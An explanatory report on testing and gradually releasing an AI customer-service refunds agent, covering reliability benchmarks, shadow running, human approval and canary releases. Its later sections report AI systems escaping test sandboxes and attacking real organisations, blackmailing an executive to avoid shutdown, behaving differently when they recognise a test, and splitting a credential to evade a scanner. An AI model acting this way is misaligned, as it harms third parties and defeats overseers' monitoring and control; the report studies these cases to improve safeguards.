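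The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and on the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that have no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the testers changed data formats or injected tool faults with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for rule violations.

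#### What the study found

Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA their costs varied widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Most models coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, scoring near 1. Rephrasing caused more trouble, and its effect varied greatly between models. On tau-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when the wording changed, but on GAIA several dropped sharply. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench's airline tools leave few ways to go wrong, while on the open web a slightly different reading of the task can lead to a completely different search.

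Calibration has improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it solved from those it failed, has improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA. Even on tau-bench, most models did no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The shop therefore can't simply let the agent pay when it reports high confidence and pass the other cases to staff. The models in the study also reported their confidence after the task was over, which would be too late to stop a payment.

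Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Across all models, however, the most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, covers the same 15 agents. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability and scores 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5.

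#### Limits of the study

The study uses two benchmarks with one harness each, and another harness could change the results. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score. A language model judged the rule violations and may have made mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero removes one source of variation, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in the study.

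The outcome measure also needs care. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2 because chance makes its results uneven. The least accurate agent on the dashboard scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault, giving 0 to every task whose runs had different outcomes. The team corrected the results after four readers reported the fault.

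The fault test was milder than a 20% rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of meeting a fault, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached it. This may partly explain the high scores. About 90% of the faults were also explicit errors such as timeouts, and none carried out an action and then lost the confirmation, the case that caused the shop's double payments.

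The paraphrases weren't always equivalent either. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. The paper describes an automatic filter for very short paraphrases but no check of their meaning.

#### Does reliability follow from capability?

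Some people object that reliability needn't be measured separately, because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can state its confidence correctly by always saying 100%. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks, and that equally accurate agents can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time.

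The dashboard has some evidence for each side. Its four most reliable agents all have an accuracy above 74%, so capability helps. But two agents with nearly the same accuracy, 50.3% and 52.8%, are reliable in very different ways. The first scores 0.96 for rephrasing and 0.55 for outcome consistency, while the second scores 0.76 and 0.73. A shop whose customers phrase their requests in many different ways might prefer the first, but it couldn't learn this from the accuracy figures alone.

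### When agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026, several organisations learned that agents in their tests had acted on real systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the best-known case on 21 July. During internal cyber security tests, its models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR investigated independently and concluded that the agents had apparently attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

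Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests had been misconfigured. A few days later, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported further cases from two independent testing bodies.

One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had run a cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

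Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, so they hadn't broken out of the sandbox. Some agents contacted real people, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Starting each trial with a fresh copy of the sandbox does not remove what earlier agents left outside it.

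The causes differed, but in each case the testers had relied on a boundary that was weaker than they thought, or on the agent's willingness to stay within the task. OpenAI and AISI had also reduced the models' usual safeguards. Testers do this to see the worst a model can do, but the sandbox then has to be secure because little else restrains the agent.

Someone has to verify a sandbox before relying on it. The sandbox needs written requirements, tests of each barrier, and a person outside the test team who tries to find gaps. Its barriers are mostly ordinary code and network settings, so the methods for rule-based software apply to them. It also needs a second barrier, in case the first fails or the model finds a route around it that nobody thought to block.

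Someone also has to watch the logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were leaving their test environments. The shop should stop all trials when an agent tries to cross a boundary, even if it fails, and restart them only after an engineer has explained the attempt.

The refunds agent can't run programs or browse the web, so it has far fewer ways to cause this kind of trouble. It is more likely to cause a mundane accident, such as emailing a stranger about a kettle refund. That could happen if a setting connects the test outbox to the real email service and an invented address happens to belong to someone.

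### When the agent recognises a test

Even a secure and realistic sandbox can give misleading results if the agent recognises a test and behaves differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The clues can be small. For example, the Princeton team removed GAIA's name from the file paths it gave to agents after finding that the name revealed they were working on a benchmark.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Models were better at recognising tests in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

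A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently because of it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model first considered whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Other differences between the runs might explain this gap, but a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research later that year found evidence of a causal effect. Models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers made them less aware.

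Models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, misbehaviour increased in some cases. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may well recognise tests more often.

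A simple calculation shows what this can do to the shop's evidence. Suppose the agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and live requests never look like tests to it. Only the unrecognised trials then reveal anything about live use:

| Share of trials recognised | Trials that count, out of 2,995 clean ones | Failure bound for live use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
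| 90% | About 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | About 30 | 1 in 10 |

The shop doesn't know which row applies, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The shop can't find out by running more trials of the same kind.

This is a worst case, and it doesn't apply equally to every kind of failure. An agent that can't work out a discount won't calculate it correctly just because it suspects a test. Evaluation awareness matters more for behaviour the model can choose to change, such as honesty, following rules and not taking shortcuts. The shop's sandbox results for discounts should therefore carry over to live use better than those for protecting customers' data, where the assurance case relies partly on simulated attacks. This is another reason to restrict the lookup tool in code.

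The shop can remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested, such as customers called "Test User 7" and orders that all arrived on the same day. It can also run each task twice, once with an added clue, such as a folder named "evaluation". If the agent checks identities more carefully with the added clue, its sandbox results are too optimistic. If it behaves the same both times, it may be ignoring the clue, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Requests from real customers avoid that ambiguity because they aren't imitations.

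## Replaying real cases, shadow running and human approval

The shop can test the agent on real requests without affecting any customer, either by replaying cases that staff have already settled or by running the agent in shadow while staff handle live requests.

Both methods use real requests, in the proportions customers send them. This can change the results substantially, as a 2022 example from medicine shows. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts a kidney obstruction in infants. In earlier tests, the model had a 0.90 chance of scoring a random infant with the obstruction higher than a random infant without it. That chance fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the model ran on new patients and doctors couldn't see its predictions. The new patients had a different mix of ages, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for such differences, the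 figure rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

Replay can cover a whole year of cases, including the holiday rush, and engineers can repeat it for every new version. Shadow running tests the agent on the newest products and frauds, and with the real delays of the lookup tools. It can also reveal simple faults quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that a component for checking an agent's output raised a false alarm on its first day in shadow mode, because star ratings naturally repeat. Engineers fixed the component that day, before it could block anything.

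### Copying a case without affecting it

For replay, the harness has to restore the data the agent would have had at the time. The current database already contains the employee's refund, and notes that staff wrote after the decision can reveal the answer. The shop therefore stores a snapshot of the order records for each customer message. The rest of the input should also match what the live agent would receive. The system in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) replays recorded decisions through the same code that builds the live model's input.

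To block the agent's actions, the harness replaces the payment and email tools with versions that record each call and send nothing. The agent's database access is also read-only, in case engineers overlooked a tool. In *AURA* (2026), agents that look for faults in recommender systems likewise can't change production data and can edit only a copy of the code. But if the payment tool returns "paid" for a blocked refund, the agent may look up the order, find no refund and try to pay it again. The harness can prevent this by showing the simulated refund in later lookups, or by ending the trial when the agent tries to pay.

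Real cases contain names, addresses and sometimes other private details, and the model usually runs on another company's servers. The shop should check what data that company may keep, send only the fields the agent needs, and delete the transcripts on a fixed date. If it replaces a customer's name, it must use the same replacement in the message and the database, or the identity check will fail. British hospitals anonymised all the data when they ran an AI system for chest X-rays in shadow mode, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

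Staff shouldn't see the agent's decisions during shadow running, because they might copy them, and agreement would then rise without any improvement in the agent. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model whose predictions were hidden from clinicians for this reason, over six months and 1,052 admissions.

### After the first difference

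Once the agent would have replied differently from the employee, a recorded case no longer shows what would have happened next. Suppose a customer who ordered two kettles writes that one arrived cracked. The employee asks for a photo, and the customer sends one. The agent would have asked which kettle it was, and nobody knows how she would have answered. Shadow running has the same weakness, because the customer is talking to the employee.

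Long tasks are affected most, because differences between the agent's moves and the employee's add up over many steps, as errors do. If the agent makes the same move as the employee 90% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, the whole record remains usable in 59% of five-step cases but only 12% of twenty-step cases.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured the effect in programming agents by restoring recorded runs partway through and letting a different model continue. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in about three quarters of runs. Only 3 to 8% of the remaining record still applied, compared with 34 to 39% after a switch at 70%. Some of this divergence was noise, since even when the same model continued from the 30% point at temperature zero, only 27% of the remaining record still applied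 for one model and 74% for the other. Both models were small and solved at most 3% of tasks, so the figures may not carry over to refunds.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for such differences by giving more weight to recorded cases in which the person did what the agent would have done. Gonuguntla notes that this fails on long tasks because very few cases match at every step.

The shop has three other options:

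| Method | After the first difference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one turn at a time | The agent returns to the recorded conversation | It never has to deal with its own mistakes |
| Simulated continuation | A language model plays the customer from there on | Real customers might react differently |
| Short supervised trial | The agent handles the real case, and a person approves its messages and payments | It takes staff time, and a missed mistake affects a customer |

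Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, evaluated a support agent at T-Tech one turn at a time. The agent received a recorded conversation up to the customer's latest message and a snapshot of the customer's data, and graders assessed only its next reply. This method makes every turn usable, but probably makes agents look better than they are on long tasks, where mistakes often occur together.

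Simulated continuations are cheap enough to run by the thousand. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with customer service experience rated simulated customers 4.12 out of 5 for realism on average. But a simulated customer can sound realistic and still accept a refusal that a real customer would dispute. The shop can test for this by taking cases in which the agent and the employee agreed, simulating the rest of each case, and comparing the results with what the real customers did.

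A simulation can also favour the agent over staff. In *Learning to Staff* (2026), an AI system for assigning warehouse workers did better in a simulation than managers' recorded decisions. Part of its lead may have come from its ability to respond to events in the simulation, since the recorded decisions were fixed.

Of the three methods, only a supervised trial shows how customers respond to the agent itself. The shop can use simulations to find the kinds of case where the agent's choices look risky, then spend its limited staff time on a few dozen real cases of each kind.

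### When the agent and the staff disagree

The shop runs the agent in shadow mode on 5,000 refund requests. The agent's decision matches the employee's in 4,600 cases and differs in 400. Experts review all 400 without knowing which decision was the agent's. They find that the agent was wrong in 200, the employee was wrong in 120, and both decisions were acceptable in 80.

These 200 mistakes amount to 4% of all requests. But the agent and the employee can also make the same mistake, for example by relying on the same outdated policy page. The experts therefore read a random fifth of the agreed cases as well:

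| | Cases | Read by experts | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and employee disagree | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Agent and employee agree | 4,600 | 920 | 10 found, so about 50 in all |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,320 | About 250, or 5% |

With only ten mistakes in the sample, the true number of mistakes among the agreed cases could be from about 27 to 92. The shop must also report the two groups separately, because the agent is wrong in half of the disagreements but in only 5% of all requests. *CARE* (2026), which describes inspections of live customer service agents, separates targeted samples from general ones to avoid this confusion.

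To pass the gate for human approval, the agent needs a failure bound of 1 in 100 for wrong refunds. Suppose 20 of the 200 mistakes were wrong refunds and the experts found none in the 920 agreed cases. The bound is then just under 1 in 100 and the agent passes. If the experts had read only 100 agreed cases and found none, the bound would be about 4 in 100. Most of the evidence for passing this gate therefore comes from cases where nobody had noticed a problem. At five minutes per case, the experts need 110 hours.

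The employee's decision is also a poor standard for judging the agent because the employee may have seen records that the agent can't. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in staff replies against the documents and records available to the agent, and could fully verify only 74.8%. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in what the agent could see. When the refunds agent disagrees with an employee who can see more, it may need access to another record rather than a better model.

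Training T-Tech's agent to follow staff's answer templates didn't make it more successful in live use. A model grader rated the version trained this way better than another version in 74% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. But in live use, the template-trained version closed 78.6% of conversations without staff, compared with 84.4% for the other.

### Proposals that a person approves

In the next stage, the agent talks to real customers, but a person approves each payment and message before it is sent. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a day, and 4% of its proposals are still wrong after engineers have fixed some of the faults found in shadow running. If reviewers miss one wrong proposal in five, they approve 8 of the 40 each day, or 0.8% of all proposals. Without approval, all 40 would be sent.

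Suppose a share e of the agent's proposals is wrong and reviewers catch a share c of those. Then a share e(1 − c) of all proposals is wrong and gets through, and removing approval multiplies live errors by 1/(1 − c). If reviewers miss one error in twenty, removing approval would increase live errors twentyfold. A clean record under good reviewers is therefore weak evidence that the agent can work alone.

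The shop measures the catch rate by planting errors. The harness occasionally swaps a correct proposal for an altered one, such as a refund of 95 dollars instead of 40, and blocks the altered version even if the reviewer approves it. The original proposal then returns to the queue, so the customer still gets the right answer. Airports test their security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

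If reviewers catch 160 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 85%. Suppose they also correctly reject 3.2% of the agent's real proposals. The share that was wrong is then

e = 3.2% / 0.80 = 4%

and 0.8% got through, or between 0.6% and 1.1% given the interval. If the catch rate were only 50%, the same 3.2% of rejections would mean that 6.4% of proposals were wrong and half of those got through. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish a good agent from an inattentive reviewer.

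Planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. Reviewers may spot nearly every wrong amount and still accept most implausible stories, so the shop should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error. It should also plant few errors, because people look harder when they expect to find something.

Before releasing the agent without reviewers, the shop must show that at most 1 in 1,000 of the agent's original proposals are wrong refunds. The shop can't establish this from planted errors, so experts must recheck about 3,000 proposals, including those that reviewers approved, which takes about 250 hours.

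### How carefully people review agents

Human review is the main form of checking in practice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners working on 86 deployed systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. But recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss a great deal.

Some of the best data on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask users to approve its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too.

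A planted error is a better test of reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. About 17% did so when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. If the shop's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, they would let through errors in 3.5% of proposals instead of 0.8%, which is hardly better than no review.

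Anthropic's automatic check, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. But Anthropic was promoting this feature, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic had earlier reported that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and said that replacing careful manual review with it was arguably a step backwards.

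Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped little in this experiment. The check let 116 commands through, and the testers rejected only 6 of them, or 5%. If the check and the testers had made mistakes independently, the testers would have rejected about 16.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. When the mistake passed the automatic tests, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who succeeded averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for the rest, so time spent may be a better sign of careful review than confidence.

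A visible failure raised participants' attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small. Overall, participants fixed 28% of hidden mistakes in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. The improvement may be partly due to practice, but it is a reason to tell reviewers which planted errors they missed.

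Better displays have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check an agent's work. Their 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they felt more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The shop's reviewers should therefore see the order, the price and the customer's own words beside the proposal, not just the agent's explanation.

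Reviewers can also act too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba in August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an agent and took over when it had trouble, instead of approving each message. Chats became shorter, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat the agent handled. Workers rescued chats with technical problems fairly well, but when the software called them in because a customer was already upset, they wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution.

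### Which actions keep approval longest

Human approval should remain a requirement longest for actions whose effects are severe and hard to undo. Anthropic sets its automatic check to block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, disabling logs and changing shared systems, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

The shop can first stop requiring approval for small refunds for clearly documented damage. Staff can make these reversible by holding each payment for an hour and cancelling any that look wrong. The shop should require approval for much longer on messages that contain an address or another person's name, because nobody can take back a disclosure. Refusals fall in between, because the shop can reverse a wrong one only if it finds out, and some customers give up without complaining.

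Approval is useful only if the reviewer can recognise the agent's mistake. When a customer claims a lamp arrived broken, the reviewer sees the same message as the agent and may have no better way to judge it. Requiring approval for every such claim would add work and make reviewers less attentive to cases where they could help. The shop should also ask for one decision per case instead of one per tool call. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual commands, although some of those rejections may reflect a change of mind.

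How much review an agent needs also depends on how well the organization using it can predict its failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

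## Releasing the agent gradually to live work

In the next stage, the agent pays refunds and answers customers without waiting for a person's approval. The shop gives it a small share of requests and raises the share as evidence accumulates. Software engineers call this a canary release, after the birds miners took underground to warn them of gas. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the exact version that passed the previous stage.
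2. Choose the first group of customers or cases.
3. Leave a similar group to the staff, for comparison.
4. Write down what will stop the release and who can stop it.
5. Rehearse the return to the old way of working.
6. Start small and raise the share in steps.

### The version, the first cases and the comparison group

The agent that goes live needs the same model version, instructions, tools and memory settings as the one the shop tested. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends recording a hash of the agent, a short code computed from its files that changes if anyone alters them. Lonkar also warns against letting the agent change itself during the release, because the shop would then be watching a different agent from the one it tested.

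Switching to a better model can break an agent that works. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 at the digital bank Nubank. GPT-4.1 looked up a customer's data before answering, without being told to. GPT-5 didn't do this until the engineers added an instruction, after which it outperformed GPT-4.1. Gupta and Braithwaite explain on Nubank's engineering blog that newer models are less likely to fill in instructions that the prompt leaves out.

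The shop can limit the agent's exposure in several ways:

| Limit | For the refunds agent | When it suits | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A random 1% of customers | When the shop needs a representative sample | Failures too rare for a small group |
| Type of task | Only damaged goods, with a photo | When the agent has known weaknesses | Mistakes in the excluded cases |
| Permissions | Staff still send any message that contains an address | When a few actions are far more harmful than the rest | How the agent would use the withheld permissions |
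| Money | At most 25 dollars per refund and 500 dollars a day | When money can repair the harm | Fraud that pays only with larger sums |

Lonkar thinks limiting traffic is enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but suggests shadow running or human approval for one that changes records. The refunds agent has been through both, so the shop gives it a random 1% of customers and keeps human approval for messages with addresses. The shop assigns by customer rather than by request so that nobody who writes twice is passed between the agent and the staff.

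Staff handle requests from a second random 1% of customers, who form the comparison group. Over 15 days, each group sends about 3,000 requests. Suppose the staff approve 60% and the agent approves 63%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. At full traffic, the gap would mean 600 more refunds a day, each of which might look defensible by itself. Experts then have to read cases from both groups to find out whether the agent is too generous or the staff are too strict.

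The groups must run at the same time so that a bad batch of kettles or a holiday rush affects both. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that with learned models, the data can shift during the comparison, and the same shift may have corrupted a new version that engineers built in response to it. The comparison also can't show whether wrong refunds have become slightly more common, because that would take tens of thousands of requests per group.

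### How fast to raise the share

If the agent pays a wrong refund in 1 request out of 1,000, the shop has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 2,995 requests. If s is the agent's share of the 20,000 daily requests, this takes

t = 2,995 / (20,000 × s)

days.

| Share | Requests a day | Time for a 95% chance of seeing a wrong refund | Expected wrong refunds in that time | Further wrong refunds if the shop notices two days late |
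|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 15 days | 3 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3 days | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 5,000 | 14 hours | 3 | 10 |
| 100% | 20,000 | Under 4 hours | 3 | 40 |

The agent makes about three mistakes during the observation period at any share of traffic, but a smaller share means fewer additional mistakes if the fault is noticed late. A two-day delay adds an average of 0.4 wrong refunds at 1% of traffic and 40 at full traffic. Delays are likely, since customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

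The times in the table assume that experts check every request on the day it arrives. The 250 hours of checking would occupy two people over 15 days, but ten people over three days. A three-day period might also miss the weekend, when customers may send different requests.

The shop also has to adjust its stopping rules at each step. At 1% of traffic, it returns the agent to human approval after three wrong refunds in a day. At 5%, an agent with exactly the permitted error rate would trigger this rule about every 12 days, and at full traffic almost every day. Raising the threshold to 6 wrong refunds a day at 5% of traffic, 14 at 25% and 36 at full traffic keeps these false alarms to fewer than one every two years.

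A daily threshold detects sudden failures but is slow to detect a moderate rise. At 1% of traffic, the daily rule would take about 12 days on average to stop an agent with an error rate of 5 in 1,000. The shop therefore adds a limit of seven wrong refunds over the 15 days. An agent at the permitted rate exceeds this limit about 1% of the time, and one with five times that rate exceeds it 98% of the time. An agent that stays within the limit but hasn't passed the gate for full use keeps its current share of traffic.

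Other signals can stop a release before anyone confirms a mistake. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests using leakage alerts and abnormal patterns of tool calls. If the agent suddenly pays many refunds without looking up the orders, the harness can stop it at once. The shop also names a person on each shift who may stop the release without asking a manager.

Rules of thumb are risky because they ignore how many requests an agent handles. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises teams to expose 5 to 10% of traffic to a change, watch response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and undo the change if results get worse. With 10% of traffic for two days, the shop's agent would handle 4,000 requests, enough to include a wrong refund at the assumed rate, but none of the signals being watched would reliably reveal it. A shop with 200 requests a day would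 have only 40 requests to judge by in the same trial.

### The way back

Restoring an earlier version of an agent takes more than its old instructions. Lonkar says teams must also restore the tool versions, the settings that route customers, and the format of the agent's memory. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* that teams often write down a rollback procedure but never rehearse it, so they discover missing permissions or instructions that don't match the tools during their first real incident.

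If the shop switches off its refunds agent, staff will initially have to take over the requests the agent was completing. At 1% of traffic, that is about 180 requests a day, or 15 hours of work at five minutes each. At full traffic, it is 18,000 requests a day, or 1,500 hours of work. If the shop has reassigned those employees, it can't switch the agent off and still serve its customers. It should therefore keep enough trained staff for the most urgent cases and, if it has to switch the agent off, tell other customers to expect a delay.

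A switch can also interrupt work in progress. Ge and colleagues report that when Anthropic updated its Claude Research system, it ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic over gradually so that running agents could finish. The shop can do the same for a routine update. In an emergency it has to stop every conversation, and someone must then look for customers who got a refund but no confirmation.

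### Where ordinary software releases are a poor guide

If a shop releases a faulty page layout, restoring the old one usually fixes the problem, but restoring an old refunds agent doesn't recover money or erase emails that the new one has already sent. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before the release, controlling them more strictly, and preparing ways to compensate for the others, such as requesting the return of an overpayment.

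Critics of gradual release object that it tests dangerous behaviour on the public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Fortune (2025) that harmful capabilities may reach the real world before developers have fully dealt with them. Limiting the agent to a small share of traffic reduces the number of people it can harm, but not the harm to each of them. It also doesn't help much with detection, since an agent that disclosed a customer's data in 1 request out of 1,000,000 would do so about once in 14 years at 1% of traffic. Gradual release is therefore a better test for wrong refunds, which the shop can afford and observe, than for disclosures.

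A crash shows up at once, but a customer whose valid claim the agent refused may not complain for weeks. Suppose such complaints arrive after 20 days. If the shop gives the agent 1% of requests for 15 days and 5% for three days before moving to 25%, the agent will have handled 16,000 requests when the first complaint arrives, compared with 4,000 if it had stayed at 1%. Each step should last long enough for the slowest signal the shop relies on to arrive.

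If engineers replace a faulty version of an agent with an earlier one, mistakes may remain in the agent's memory. For example, if the faulty version recorded that a customer had confirmed her identity when she hadn't, the restored version may act on that note. Lonkar suggests restoring a saved copy of the memory, though this also deletes everything correct that the agent has recorded since the copy was made. If the harness labels each note with the version that wrote it, engineers can remove only the suspect ones. The notes can also spoil the comparison group if staff read them.

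The first users may not be typical. Employees and volunteers tend to know what the agent can do and word their requests accordingly. Selecting users at random solves this for honest customers, but not for fraudsters. When the agent handles 1% of traffic, someone who has found a way to trick it can do so only if his account is in the agent's group, and most of the people he tells can't use the trick at all. The rate of wrong refunds may therefore rise as the agent handles more traffic, even though the agent hasn't changed.

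### Staged releases at OpenAI and Nubank

A limited release can reveal a problem with an agent but can't undo its effects, as OpenAI found with the model for long tasks that it paused and later restored for limited internal use. The company had told the model to post the results of a public programming contest only on its internal Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

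In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. Checks on single actions miss such behaviour, so OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. The company then replayed situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the misconduct they missed to be low in severity.

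OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. But it gives no catch rate, and the replays didn't always lead the model to attempt the same misconduct. The case is evidence that limited use finds failures the tests missed, but it is weaker evidence that the new safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with limits on users and permissions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers,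 which Fortune (2026) describes as a handful of partners, received the most advanced cyber functions.

Wider access to those functions was to come through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had introduced two levels of access for approved defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised model on 5 November, also with access through Daybreak. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, identifies it as an Astra model. The general model was due to reach paying customers within days, while two months later OpenAI still vetted the users of its strongest cyber functions. Restricting those functions for longer fits their risk, but a few days is long enough to find only frequent failures in the general model.

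OpenAI also gave Astra a monitor that can stop unauthorised activity, even though the model had done well in tests. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of trials to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who use the model through their own software, the task stops, so their harness has to handle half-finished work.

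Nubank's experience is closest to the shop's. Gupta and colleagues describe five customer service agents at the bank, which has more than 100 million users. New versions start with 1 to 5% of traffic while engineers watch customer satisfaction, errors, and how often the agent passes customers to staff. For questions about card delivery, the bank launched ten variants one after another or in parallel, each at 1% of traffic, and then raised their shares. The agents make no irrevocable decisions about credit, and engineers design the tools so that repeating a tool call does no further harm.

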